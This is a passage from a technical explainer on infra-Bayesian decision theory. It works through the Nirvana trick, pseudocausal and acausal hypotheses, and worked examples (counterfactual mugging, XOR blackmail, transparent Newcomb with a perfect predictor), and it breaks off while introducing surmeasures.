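The enlarged belief function passes the causal test that the original failed. It failed before because the a-measure for paying projects to $10,000 on tails, while the only a-measure for refusing projected to $0 on tails. Injection adds a second a-measure for refusing, which puts 0.5 on "heads, refuse, Nirvana" and 0.5 on "tails, $10,000". This one agrees with the a-measure for paying when both are projected onto the silent policy, so an outcome function can use the two together. That outcome function describes the environment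 EXPECT-PAY, so injection has recovered the hard-coded environment from the belief function alone.

### Theorem 3.1

Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 3.1 extends this from one example to every pseudocausal hypothesis, where a *hypothesis* is a belief function that meets their general regularity conditions. They state the theorem for hypotheses defined only on stubs. This loses little generality, because another of their theorems recovers the rest of a hypothesis from its values on stubs.

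One can prove that adding Nirvana by injection turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that deleting every a-measure that gives Nirvana some weight then recovers exactly the original hypothesis. Deleting Nirvana from any causal hypothesis likewise leaves a pseudocausal one, but adding it again need not restore the original causal hypothesis.

The pseudocausal condition ensures that deleting Nirvana recovers the original hypothesis exactly. Injection can add an a-measure to a policy's set without attaching Nirvana only if the policy can produce all of the a-measure's histories without changes. Under the pseudocausal condition, such an a-measure was already in the policy's set, so deleting Nirvana leaves nothing new behind. The coin that could only land tails violates this condition. Injection would add the refuser's "tails, $0" to the payer's set with no Nirvana attached,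 and deleting Nirvana would not remove it.

Proposition 1 turns causal hypotheses into sets of weighted environments. Together with the theorem, it lets us describe the same agent in two ways. We can leave out Nirvana, which some readers may find ugly, and work with the belief function, or we can accept Nirvana so that every hypothesis is a set of environments. The agent pays in counterfactual mugging under either description.

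### Would an optimist do as well?

The Nirvana trick depends on how the agent handles its uncertainty between the environments. A Bayesian agent that gave both environments some probability would assign infinite expected utility to both paying and refusing, so it would have no reason to choose one over the other.

An agent that scores each policy by its *best* case also pays, provided a contradiction brings an infinite penalty instead of an infinite reward. The mismatched pairings are then worth minus infinity, so the best case is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. Kosoy has agreed that best-case choice combined with a penalty gives the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. The penalty has to go with the best-case rule, because a worst-case agent facing infinite penalties would score every policy at minus infinity and have no reason to prefer one to another.

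The two rules agree because excluding the mismatched pairings leaves only one number in each row of the table, so an optimist and a pessimist use the same value. The decision to pay therefore doesn't support pessimism in particular.

The rules lead to different choices when the agent is also unsure about something else, such as whether the predictor is honest or a fraud who never hands over the $10,000. Paying is worth $4,950 if the predictor is honest and −$50 if he is a fraud. Refusing is worth $0 either way, so an optimist pays and a pessimist refuses.

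In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that worst-case choice guarantees an agent at least the expected utility it calculated, provided its set contains the true environment. The pessimist who refuses the possible fraud calculated $0 and gets $0, while the optimist calculated $4,950 and may lose $50 on average. Kosoy extends this argument to learning. If a class of hypotheses is learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, a sufficiently patient agent does about as well in the long run as that hypothesis guarantees. She says that best-case choice offers nothing comparable. She also mentions an unpublished theorem that almost any performance guarantee one might want can be expressed as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, but this is hard to assess without a published proof.

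This is a good reason to build the theory on the worst case, if one wants guarantees. Planning for the worst case need not make the agent too cautious to deal with predictors, because the agent can hold several hypotheses. Suppose it gives prior probability w to the hypothesis that the predictor is honest, and 1 − w to the hypothesis that he may be either honest or a fraud. Paying then scores 4,950w − 50(1 − w), which is positive when w is greater than 0.01.

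The $4,950 depends on the predictor being right. No real predictor sends people to Nirvana for proving him wrong, so the hypothesis doesn't include games in which he can make mistakes, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. If he wrongly expects a payer to refuse, the payer loses $100 on heads and gets nothing on tails, an average loss of $50.

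## XOR blackmail, and the trick with a finite reward

In counterfactual mugging, an infinite reward stopped Murphy from using a wrong guess about the agent's policy. A finite reward is easier to calculate with and is often enough. It works well, for example, in *XOR blackmail*, where an agent's reply to a letter affects whether the letter arrives.

The agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can perfectly predict how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The letter claims that exactly one of these statements is true:

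- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter if this claim is true and otherwise sends nothing. The agent knows all of this. (XOR means "exclusive or", one or the other but not both.)

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
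| Would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An agent that would pay has a 99% chance of getting a letter, and one that would refuse has a 1% chance. Both have a 1% chance of termites.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays when it gets the letter. If it pays, the letter can only be true because there are no termites, so it expects to lose $1,000. If it refuses, the letter can only be true because there are termites, so it expects to lose $1 million. Everyone who gets a letter and pays has no termites, but only because payers with termites never get a letter.

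Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because someone holding the letter would lose $1,000 by paying and do nothing about the termites. Updateless decision theory also recommends refusing, since that policy saves $990 on average. Refusing is therefore easier to accept than paying in counterfactual mugging, where the better policy requires a sacrifice from someone who has already seen the coin land.

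### An observation that depends on a later choice

The agent has two policies, which differ only in their reply to a letter:

- Θ(pay) contains the a-measure with weight 0.99 on "letter, pay, −$1,000", weight 0.01 on "no letter, −$1,000,000", and b = 0.
- Θ(refuse) contains the a-measure with weight 0.01 on "letter, refuse, −$1,000,000", weight 0.99 on "no letter, $0", and b = 0.

In counterfactual mugging, the coin has the same odds for payers and refusers, and the policy only affects the payout after tails. In XOR blackmail, the policy changes the odds of the first observation. An environment has to assign the letter a single probability before the agent replies, and that probability can't be both 99% and 1%, so this belief function is not causal.

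The hypothesis meets the pseudocausal condition from the previous section. Each policy's a-measure gives some weight to a history in which the agent answers the letter differently from how the other policy would. Neither policy can therefore produce all of the other's histories, so the condition never requires either policy's set to include the other's a-measure.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the part of the 2020 sequence that defines the classes, lists XOR blackmail as pseudocausal. Its informal reason is that a perfect predictor causes no difficulty if the agent accepts a worse result in a bad situation to prevent that situation from arising. An agent that refuses to pay always has termites if it gets a letter, but refusing makes the letter rare.

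### Treating a contradiction as missing probability

Diffractor and Vanessa first described the Nirvana trick with a reward that could be "high or infinite", then developed the infinite version, which complicates the mathematics in several places. For example, to mix causal hypotheses into a prior, an agent has to remove Nirvana from them first and restore it afterwards. When the agent updates, any Nirvana in a discarded branch would make b infinite, so the agent has to delete the possibilities that contain it. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* suggests that a finite reward would remove almost all of these complications.

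Gelb uses a finite version in the fifth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Her model has no Nirvana observation. When the agent contradicts the hard-coded policy, the probability of that history disappears.

To keep track of this, she replaces probability distributions with *contributions*. A contribution gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. If they add up to 0.99, the missing 0.01 is the probability of a contradiction.

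Gelb's losses run from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The expected loss of a contribution is the sum of each outcome's weight times its loss. Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction has a loss of zero, the same as the best outcome.

This is equivalent to using an a-measure. If utility is 1 minus loss, a contribution with total weight 0.99 corresponds to the a-measure with the same weights and b = 0.01. In general, if w is the weight of an outcome and L is its loss, then:

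m(U) + b = Σ w(1 − L) + (1 − Σ w) = 1 − Σ wL

Here b records the utility assigned to impossible branches, whereas after an update it recorded the expected utility from branches that did not happen.

Gelb's full model is a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard reinforcement learning model in which actions change a hidden state and the agent sees only observations. In the "supra" version, Murphy can choose among several possible state changes. The model is "fuzzy" because the probabilities may add up to less than 1.

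For a problem with a predictor, the hidden state consists of a guess about the agent's policy and the observations so far. The model runs as follows:

1. Murphy chooses the guess.
2. While the agent's actions match the guess, the rules of the problem give the probabilities of the next observation.
3. If an action contradicts the guess, the history stops and its probability disappears.
4. At the end of a round, Murphy chooses a new guess for the next one.

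### The agent refuses

In XOR blackmail, let losing nothing count as a loss of 0, losing $1,000 as 0.001 and losing $1 million as 1. Murphy can choose between two guesses, EXPECT-PAY and EXPECT-REFUSE.

First suppose that the agent pays:

- Under EXPECT-PAY, the guess is right. The agent gets a letter with probability 0.99 and pays, and it has termites without a letter with probability 0.01. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.
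- Under EXPECT-REFUSE, a letter arrives with probability 0.01. The agent pays, contradicting the guess, so this probability disappears. With probability 0.99 there is no letter and no loss. The expected loss is 0.

Now suppose that it refuses:

- Under EXPECT-PAY, a letter arrives with probability 0.99, and refusing makes that probability disappear. With probability 0.01 there is no letter, but there are termites. The expected loss is 0.01.
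- Under EXPECT-REFUSE, the guess is right. The agent has termites and a letter with probability 0.01, and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is again 0.01.

| | EXPECT-PAY | EXPECT-REFUSE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | max(0.01099, 0) = 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | max(0.01, 0.01) = 0.01 |

The agent refuses because 0.01 is the smaller worst-case loss. Converted back to dollars, the worst cases are $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, which are the true average losses. If the game repeats, these values are the same in every round, so an agent whose hypotheses include this model can have low regret only if it learns to refuse.

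When the agent refuses, Murphy is indifferent between the guesses because guessing wrongly cannot make termites more likely than 1%. An infinite reward would give him a reason to avoid the wrong guess, but the agent only needs a wrong guess to leave it no worse off than a right one.

The agent also refuses after the letter has arrived, as dynamic consistency requires. It still counts the loss from the branch without a letter, so the four numbers in the table stay the same.

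The agent would refuse in this problem even without the rule about contradictions. If the model allows an agent to pay under EXPECT-REFUSE, that agent pays the blackmailer and still has termites in the 1% of cases where a letter arrives, for an average loss of $10,010. Refusing costs an average of $10,000 under either guess, so it is better.

The result is therefore only weak evidence that the Nirvana trick is necessary. It is useful because it shows that the same method can agree with causal decision theory in XOR blackmail and with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem with a closed box.

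### A stricter pseudocausal condition

The 2021 version of the theory uses the finite reward to define pseudocausal belief functions. The defining condition compares an agent's outcomes when the world responds to its actual policy with its outcomes when the world responds to a different policy.

Suppose the agent follows π′, but the world responds as though the agent followed π. We evaluate the a-measures in Θ(π) by giving each history that π′ can produce its usual utility and every other history utility 1. The worst-case value must be at least that of Θ(π′).

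In symbols, for all policies π and π′ and every utility function U with values between 0 and 1:

min over (m, b) in Θ(π) of [ m(U on histories π′ can produce) + m(histories π′ cannot produce) + b ] ≥ min over (m, b) in Θ(π′) of [ m(U) + b ]

In other words, a wrong prediction must never be worse for the agent than a right one.

XOR blackmail satisfies this inequality for the utility function we have been using. An agent that pays gets 1 if the blackmailer expects it to refuse and 0.98901 if he expects it to pay. An agent that refuses gets 0.99 either way. But the condition has to hold for *every* utility function, because it classifies what can happen regardless of what the agent wants.

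The belief function with one a-measure for each policy fails this test. To see why, let U be 0 on "no letter, $0" and 1 on every other history. These preferences are unrealistic for a homeowner, but the condition still has to hold for this U.

Suppose the agent pays while the blackmailer expects it to refuse. The a-measure in Θ(refuse) gives weight 0.99 to "no letter, $0", which a payer can produce and which has utility 0. It gives the remaining 0.01 to a history where the agent refuses, which a payer cannot produce, so that history counts as utility 1 and the total is 0.01.

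If the blackmailer correctly predicts a payer, both possible histories have utility 1, so the total is 1. The condition fails because it would require 0.01 to be at least 1.

We can repair this by adding the outcome of the wrong prediction to the payer's set. The new a-measure has weight 0.99 on "no letter, $0" and b = 0.01. With the strange utility function, the worst case for paying drops from 1 to 0.01, and the inequality holds.

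The refuser's set needs a similar addition, because the original belief function also fails in the other direction. If U is 0 on "no letter, −$1,000,000" and 1 elsewhere, a refuser gets 0.99 when the blackmailer expects it to pay and 1 when he correctly expects it to refuse. Adding the a-measure with weight 0.01 on "no letter, −$1,000,000" and b = 0.99 fixes this. With both additions, the belief function satisfies the 2021 condition for every utility function.

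Gelb's model already includes both additions. They are the a-measures for paying under EXPECT-REFUSE and refusing under EXPECT-PAY, with the missing probability recorded as b. With the actual losses in XOR blackmail, neither changes the worst case or the agent's decision.

The original belief function passes the 2020 condition because that condition ignores an a-measure if there is any chance of exposing the wrong prediction. The 2021 condition also depends on how large that chance is. If impossible histories counted as infinite utility instead of 1, both failed comparisons would have infinity on the left, and the original belief function would pass.

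Whether the label "pseudocausal" applies therefore depends on the value assigned to a contradiction and on whether the belief function includes wrong predictions, neither of which the blackmail story determines.

### When the agent can rarely expose a wrong guess

A finite reward works well in XOR blackmail because Murphy gains nothing by guessing wrongly. In counterfactual mugging, however, a wrong guess can cost a payer $10,000 on tails, and the payer can prove the guess wrong only on heads. If heads is rare, a finite reward may not offset the loss.

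Suppose the coin lands heads only 10% of the time. On Gelb's scale, receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0, paying $100 is a loss of 1, and receiving nothing is a loss of about 0.990.

If the predictor correctly expects the agent to pay, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If he expects the agent to refuse, paying on heads creates a contradiction, so the 10% chance of heads adds no loss. On tails the agent receives nothing, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891.

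Murphy therefore chooses the wrong guess, and the model assigns a loss of 0.891 to paying, when the true loss is 0.1. In dollars, that is a value of $1,000 instead of the correct $8,990. The agent still pays, because refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.990, or $0.

The error grows as heads becomes less likely:

| Chance of heads | True value of paying | Value in the model | Reward needed to deter Murphy |
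|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | $4,950 | $9,900 |
| 10% | $8,990 | $1,000 | $89,900 |
| 1% | $9,899 | $100 | $989,900 |

Since a contradiction is worth only $10,000 in the model, Murphy prefers to guess wrongly whenever the chance of heads, p, is less than about 49.75%. Paying is then worth $10,000p, which is more than the $0 from refusing as long as p is not zero.

But a model that gets this comparison right can still lead the agent to choose badly in other decisions. Suppose heads has a 10% chance and somebody offers the agent $2,000 not to play. The agent takes the offer because playing and paying is worth only $1,000 in the model. An agent using the infinite reward would turn it down and play for an average of $8,990.

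No finite reward prevents this error for every chance of heads, because the values in the last column of the table grow without limit as heads becomes rarer. Delay can cause a similar problem if Nirvana gives the agent the maximum reward at every step after it arrives, because an agent that values later rewards less will place little value on exposing a wrong guess in the distant future.

The version with a finite reward works with ordinary bounded losses and makes hypotheses easier to combine, but it can undervalue a policy when the agent has little chance to expose a wrong guess. Repeating the game can help by giving the agent more chances. The way the agent updates also provides a reason to use maximal utility.

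## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor

If the agent *never* gets a chance to prove a prediction wrong, even an infinite Nirvana reward fails, because Murphy can use the wrong prediction without risking Nirvana. This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent.

The sums are the same as before, but the agent now sees whether the box that may hold $1 million is full or empty before it chooses. It might respond differently to a full box and an empty one, so the predictor needs a rule about which response counts. Gelb compares two rules:

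- In the *empty-box version*, the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent would two-box on seeing it empty, and otherwise fills it.
- In the *full-box version*, the predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty.

The predictor is never wrong in either version. The agent has four policies:

| Policy | Empty-box version | Full-box version |
|---|---|---|
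| Always one-box | Full, gets $1,000,000 | Full, gets $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Empty, gets $1,000 | Full, gets $1,000,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Full, gets $1,001,000 | Empty, gets $0 |
| Always two-box | Empty, gets $1,000 | Empty, gets $1,000 |

(Kosoy and Appel label these policies with a pair of numbers, giving the response to a full box first. Gelb gives the response to an empty box first, so the same label can mean opposite policies.)

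An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes whatever it sees, for the same reason as before, and gets $1,000 in either version. An agent that follows evidential decision theory has a different problem in the full-box version. Nobody there ever sees a full box and takes both, so an agent that sees a full box can't work out what to expect from taking both without conditioning on an event of probability zero. Gelb calls evidential decision theory ill-posed in such cases.

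An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest payoff in the table. In the empty-box version, it two-boxes if the box is full and would one-box if it were empty. The predictor therefore fills the box, and the agent never has to leave $1,000 beside an empty one. In the full-box version, the agent one-boxes when it sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 behind. Its response to an empty box makes no difference, since it never sees one.

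### A wrong prediction that the agent can refute

The Nirvana trick works in the empty-box version, with guesses about the agent's policy hard-coded as in counterfactual mugging.

The best policy is to two-box if the box is full and one-box if it is empty. Murphy can keep the million from an agent with this policy only by choosing the guess that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box. The box is then empty and the agent one-boxes, which contradicts the guess. This leads to Nirvana with certainty, so Murphy avoids that guess.

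Across the 16 pairings of a policy with a guess, each policy's worst case equals its true payoff in the table. Some wrong guesses never lead to Nirvana, but they don't hurt the agent. For example, suppose the agent would one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty, and the guess is that it always one-boxes. The box is full, the agent one-boxes as predicted, and it gets $1 million. A correct prediction would give it only $1,000, so Murphy would not choose this wrong guess.

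These harmless mistakes complicate the classification. The pseudocausal condition is that an outcome possible under one policy must be possible under any other policy that could produce all of the outcome's histories. It fails if we give each policy only its true outcome from the table. An agent that always one-boxes gets "full, one-box, $1,000,000". An agent that one-boxes if full and two-boxes if empty could also produce this history, but its set of possible outcomes contains only "empty, two-box, $1,000". Similarly, an agent that always two-boxes could produce "full, two-box, $1,001,000", but its set lacks that outcome.

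Adding the two missing outcomes makes the belief function pseudocausal. Both are better for the agent than the outcome already in the set, so adding them doesn't change any worst case when more money means more utility. Similarly, in XOR blackmail, adding the results of wrong predictions didn't affect the decision.

Gelb defines pseudocausality in a way that makes these additions unnecessary. Her condition applies to the decision problem, including its payoffs, whereas Kosoy and Appel's applies to a belief function whatever the agent wants. A problem is pseudocausal in her sense if it has an optimal policy π\* such that:

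- whenever π\* could produce every history that has some probability under another policy π, π is optimal too.

In other words, the outcome of any worse policy must include an action that π\* would not take in the same situation. The best policy in the empty-box version two-boxes when the box is full and one-boxes when it is empty. Each of the other three policies leads to a history in which the agent departs from this policy, so the problem meets the condition.

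### A wrong prediction that keeps the agent out

The full-box version fails both conditions. An agent that always two-boxes produces the history "empty, two-box, $1,000". An agent that one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty has a policy consistent with this history, so the pseudocausal condition requires the history to be possible for that agent too. But the predictor fills the box for that agent, so the history can't occur.

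We could add the outcome anyway, as we did in the empty-box version, but here that would lower the policy's worst case from $1 million to $1,000. Always one-boxing could produce "empty, one-box, $0", which is the outcome for an agent that would two-box if the box is full and one-box if it is empty. Adding that outcome would lower the worst case for always one-boxing from $1 million to $0.

Hard-coding the policies lets in the same bad outcomes. The columns here are guesses about the agent's policy, and the rows are the policies it might actually have:

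| Actual policy | Guess: always one-box | Guess: one-box if full, two-box if empty | Guess: two-box if full, one-box if empty | Guess: always two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| Always two-box | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

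In the second row, the agent would one-box if it saw a full box, but Murphy chooses the guess that it always two-boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent two-boxes as guessed. The guess is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, which it never sees, so the agent cannot reach Nirvana and gets only $1,000.

The agent is therefore indifferent between this policy, which actually earns $1 million, and always two-boxing, which earns $1,000. It has learned nothing useful about how to respond to a full box. It ranks always one-boxing, the other policy that actually earns $1 million, among the worst.

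Gelb's finite reward gives the same worst cases. She concludes that an agent can have low regret on her model whether it one-boxes or two-boxes when it sees a full box, because under every policy it learns to expect an empty one. This is her only example where infra-Bayesian decision theory fails to recommend the optimal policy, even in the limit of many rounds.

That conclusion applies to the model with hard-coded guesses. The original belief function, which has one outcome for each policy, still ranks the policies correctly. The failure comes from replacing it with a set of ordinary environments.

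### Making a bad situation worse, or a good one

Appel gives a rule of thumb for telling which problems with perfect predictors cause this trouble. It depends on the sacrifice that the best policy requires:

- If the agent must be willing to make a *bad* situation worse in order to *prevent* it, the problem is pseudocausal.
- If the agent must be willing to make a *good* situation worse in order to make it *possible*, the problem is acausal and not pseudocausal.

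In the empty-box version, an agent that finds the box empty makes a bad situation worse by one-boxing, because it gives up the last $1,000. But an agent willing to one-box when the box is empty never finds it empty. In the full-box version, one-boxing makes the good situation of finding the box full slightly worse, but only an agent willing to one-box then ever finds the box full.

The rule works because a wrong prediction affects whether the agent gets to make the sacrifice. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent not to make it, a bad situation that the sacrifice would have prevented comes about, and the agent can then make the sacrifice and refute the prediction. But if a good situation depends on the sacrifice, the same wrong prediction keeps that situation from coming about, so the agent never gets the chance to make the sacrifice.

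In another example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and gives him a lift only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. Once he is safe, paying leaves him slightly worse off, but his willingness to pay makes the rescue possible. If the driver wrongly predicts that the traveller won't pay, she leaves him in the desert, where he can't show that he would have paid.

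The rule doesn't cover every problem. In counterfactual mugging, paying makes the agent worse off on heads, but the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent's policy, so paying neither prevents the situation nor makes it possible. The problem is pseudocausal because the agent still has a 50% chance of being asked for the money if the prediction is wrong. When the rule gives no clear answer, we can check directly whether every harmful wrong prediction leaves the agent some chance of acting contrary to it.

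If Nirvana is infinite, the full-box version would be pseudocausal if the predictor had any fixed chance of filling the box by mistake. A perfect predictor has no such chance, and Kosoy and Appel describe several ways to deal with this.

### Using the acausal belief function directly

The simplest option is to give up on ordinary environments. The belief function for the full-box version contains no Nirvana and assigns each policy its true outcome:

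- Θ(always one-box) contains "full, one-box, $1,000,000".
- Θ(one-box if full, two-box if empty) also contains "full, one-box, $1,000,000".
- Θ(two-box if full, one-box if empty) contains "empty, one-box, $0".
- Θ(always two-box) contains "empty, two-box, $1,000".

Each of these has weight 1 and b = 0. An agent that uses Θ chooses one of the two policies worth $1 million, so it one-boxes when it sees a full box.

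Θ is an *acausal* hypothesis. A belief function is acausal if it is free of Nirvana and meets the general conditions that Kosoy and Appel place on every hypothesis. Pseudocausal hypotheses are therefore acausal too, but the full-box version is acausal without being pseudocausal.

Most of the general conditions are technical. For example, each policy's set must be closed and convex, and what the hypothesis allows over finite times must agree with what it allows over infinite ones. But one condition restricts predictors by requiring that a change to the agent's policy in the very distant future have only a small effect on what happens now.

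Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem every day. The condition allows a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will one-box on each of the next 100 days. It excludes a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will one-box every day forever, because two-boxing just once, on day one million, would leave today's box empty.

Kosoy and Appel need this condition to prove that a best policy exists. Without it, a predictor could pay the agent 1 − 1/n today, where n is the first day on which the agent will two-box, and nothing if the agent will never two-box. The agent can always earn more by two-boxing one day later, but earns nothing by never two-boxing, so no policy is best.

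### Theorem 6

Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 6 shows that acausal hypotheses can represent a wide range of problems. It starts from a set S of policy-dependent environments that must jointly satisfy the requirement about the distant future. For any positive number, however small, there must be a single time such that changing the policy only after that time alters the current behaviour of each environment in S by no more than that number. This holds automatically if S is finite and each environment satisfies the requirement by itself.

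To build a belief function from S, we run a policy in each environment, record the resulting probabilities over histories and set b = 0. Doing this for every policy gives a collection of a-measures, which we then put into the standard form by adding mixtures and limits, padding the sets with a-measures that can't lower the minimum, and rescaling the utilities. The theorem says that this always produces an acausal hypothesis Θ, and that for every utility function U:

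the policies π that maximise inf over e in S of E(U | π, e) = the policies π that maximise E_Θ(π)(U)

The left side is the choice of an updateless agent that judges each policy by its worst expected utility across S ("inf" is the minimum, or the limiting value if there is no minimum). The right side is the choice of the infra-Bayesian agent. If S contains only one policy-dependent environment, the minimum has no effect, and the infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an agent using updateless decision theory.

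The two versions of transparent Newcomb give a small example with a real minimum. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor is perfect but doesn't know which rule he uses, so S contains both versions:

| Policy | Empty-box version | Full-box version | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
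| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent always one-boxes. An updateless Bayesian would too, unless it gave the empty-box version a probability above about 99.9%. The extra $1,000 from two-boxing when the box is full would then be worth the risk.

The theorem covers unreliable predictors as well as perfect ones, since a policy-dependent environment can include any probability of error. It also covers environments that don't depend on the policy. But it assumes the agent remembers its past observations and actions. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel had not fitted the absent-minded driver problem into the theory as of 2020. In that problem, a driver passes two identical junctions and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first.

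It is not very surprising that the two sides are equal, because the construction records the outcome of each policy and then takes the same minimum. It is harder to show that the result always meets the general conditions. Because it does, the rest of the theory applies, and the agent can update an acausal hypothesis and remain dynamically consistent.

### Looking at a full box

Dynamic consistency has a strange consequence in the full-box version. Suppose the agent would two-box if it saw an empty box, but it sees a full one. It updates as before, moving the expected utility from everywhere else into b.

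If the agent one-boxes, its complete policy is to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty. All the weight in that policy's a-measure lies on the full branch, so b is zero and one-boxing is worth $1 million. If the agent two-boxes, its complete policy is to always two-box. That policy's a-measure gives no weight to a full box, and its only outcome is an empty box and $1,000. The update moves that $1,000 into b, so two-boxing is worth $1,000.

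The agent sees $1,001,000 in the two boxes but assigns a value of $1,000 to taking both. This is consistent with its hypothesis, because a perfect predictor never shows a full box to someone who would take both. If the agent could take both and leave with $1,001,000, the hypothesis would be false. A two-boxer can reply that the money is visibly there and that the agent should doubt the predictor before it doubts what it sees. Theorem 6 doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes the description of the predictor is correct.

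The agent does drop the hypothesis in one case, when it would one-box on seeing a full box but finds an empty one. The hypothesis gives this observation no weight, whichever way the agent responds. Both responses therefore have the same value, all of it in b. The update divides by the gap between the best and worst values the agent could still get, and this gap is zero, so the update is undefined. If the agent's prior includes other hypotheses under which its action still matters, this one drops out and the agent decides using the others.

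Using Θ directly therefore gives the updateless answer and a workable way to update, but the agent can no longer describe its beliefs as a set of ordinary environments. Kosoy and Appel therefore also looked for ways to keep the environments.

### Exploration

In the full-box version, the agent cannot refute a wrong guess because the guess keeps the agent from seeing a full box. If the box were sometimes filled by chance anyway, the agent could refute it.

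Kosoy and Appel suggest *exploration*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning where an agent sometimes acts differently from its plan in order to learn. In their setup, the agent forms an intention when it sees the box, and then, with a small probability ε, a random device makes it do the opposite. The predictor knows in advance when this will happen, and on those occasions he also reverses his usual choice of whether to fill the box.

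The hard-coded policy is now a guess about the agent's *intentions*. The agent goes to Nirvana if it intends something that the guess rules out, whatever it ends up doing. So the intention counts as the agent's action, and the device that may reverse it is part of the environment. The agent's policy remains deterministic, as the theory requires.

Consider again an agent that intends to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty, when the guess is that it always intends to two-box:

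1. Normally, the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent intends to two-box, as the guess requires, and gets $1,000.
2. With probability ε, exploration happens, and the predictor fills the box. The agent sees a full box and intends to one-box, although the device makes it reach for both. Its intention contradicts the guess, so it goes to Nirvana.

The wrong guess now has infinite expected value for the agent, as does every other wrong guess, so Murphy avoids them all. Whatever the guess, the agent has some chance of seeing a full box and some chance of seeing an empty one, so its action can reveal any mistake about its intentions.

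Exploration changes the payoffs a little. If ε is 1%, the policies have these values when the guess is right:

| Intention | Normal (99%) | Exploring (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full, $1,000,000 | Empty, takes both, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Full, $1,000,000 | Empty, takes one, $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Empty, $0 | Full, takes one, $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
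| Always two-box | Empty, $1,000 | Full, takes one, $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

The agent intends to one-box from a full box, as it should. It also gains a slight preference for intending to one-box from an empty box, but only because the device reverses that intention and makes it take the $1,000.

Exploration fixes the problem only if the predictor fills the box on exploring rounds. If the predictor left it empty, the agent would sometimes take the wrong number of boxes after seeing an empty one, but would still never see a full one. Exploration therefore changes the decision problem as much as it changes the agent, and it's unclear why a real predictor would cooperate.

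In a single game, exploration also works only if the reward for Nirvana is very large. With ε at 1%, a wrong guess lowers the agent's normal payoff from $1 million to $1,000, and the agent has only a 1% chance of refuting it. Nirvana must be worth at least $98,901,000 to deter Murphy. If it were worth only $1 million, the largest payoff in the table, intending to one-box when the box is full and two-box when it is empty would have a worst case of $10,990. Always intending to two-box has the same value, so the agent would again be indifferent between the two policies.

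### Why the limit fails

Another idea is to treat a perfect predictor as the limit of predictors whose error rate goes to zero. Suppose the predictor errs with probability ε, and the guess is that the agent always two-boxes. The box is then empty with probability 1 − ε and full with probability ε. An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box goes to Nirvana with probability ε.

For this agent, the guess has the following expected values as ε shrinks:

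| ε | Probability of Nirvana | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | ∞ |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | ∞ |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | ∞ |
| 0 | 0 | $1,000 |

The value is infinite for every ε > 0 but $1,000 at ε = 0, so it jumps even though the probabilities approach their limit smoothly. (Kosoy and Appel use boxes of $100 and $1, so in their version the value at ε = 0 is $1.)

The jump matters because the theory works with closed sets. Suppose the agent knows only that ε is greater than zero and at most 0.01. Murphy avoids the wrong guess for every ε in this range. But closing the set of environments adds the limit where ε is zero. In that environment, the wrong guess leads to "empty, two-box, $1,000" with no chance of Nirvana, so Murphy can use it.

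The order of the steps matters. If we delete everything that gives Nirvana some probability before adding the limits, we remove the wrong guess. For the agent that one-boxes if full and two-boxes if empty, this leaves a probability of 1 − ε of "full, one-box, $1,000,000" and ε of "empty, two-box, $1,000". As ε goes to 0, the limit is the correct outcome, a full box with certainty.

This gives the right belief function for a perfect predictor, but the result still isn't pseudocausal, so we can't turn it into a set of ordinary environments. The comparison suggests that Murphy should be able to use a limit only if it is a limit of possibilities that are free of Nirvana. If the possibilities approach the limit by making Nirvana ever less likely, the limit should keep some trace of Nirvana.

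### Surmeasures

Kosoy and Appel keep this trace by letting Nirvana be possible with infinitesimal probability. A *surmeasure* consists of:

- a measure over histories, and
- a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana.

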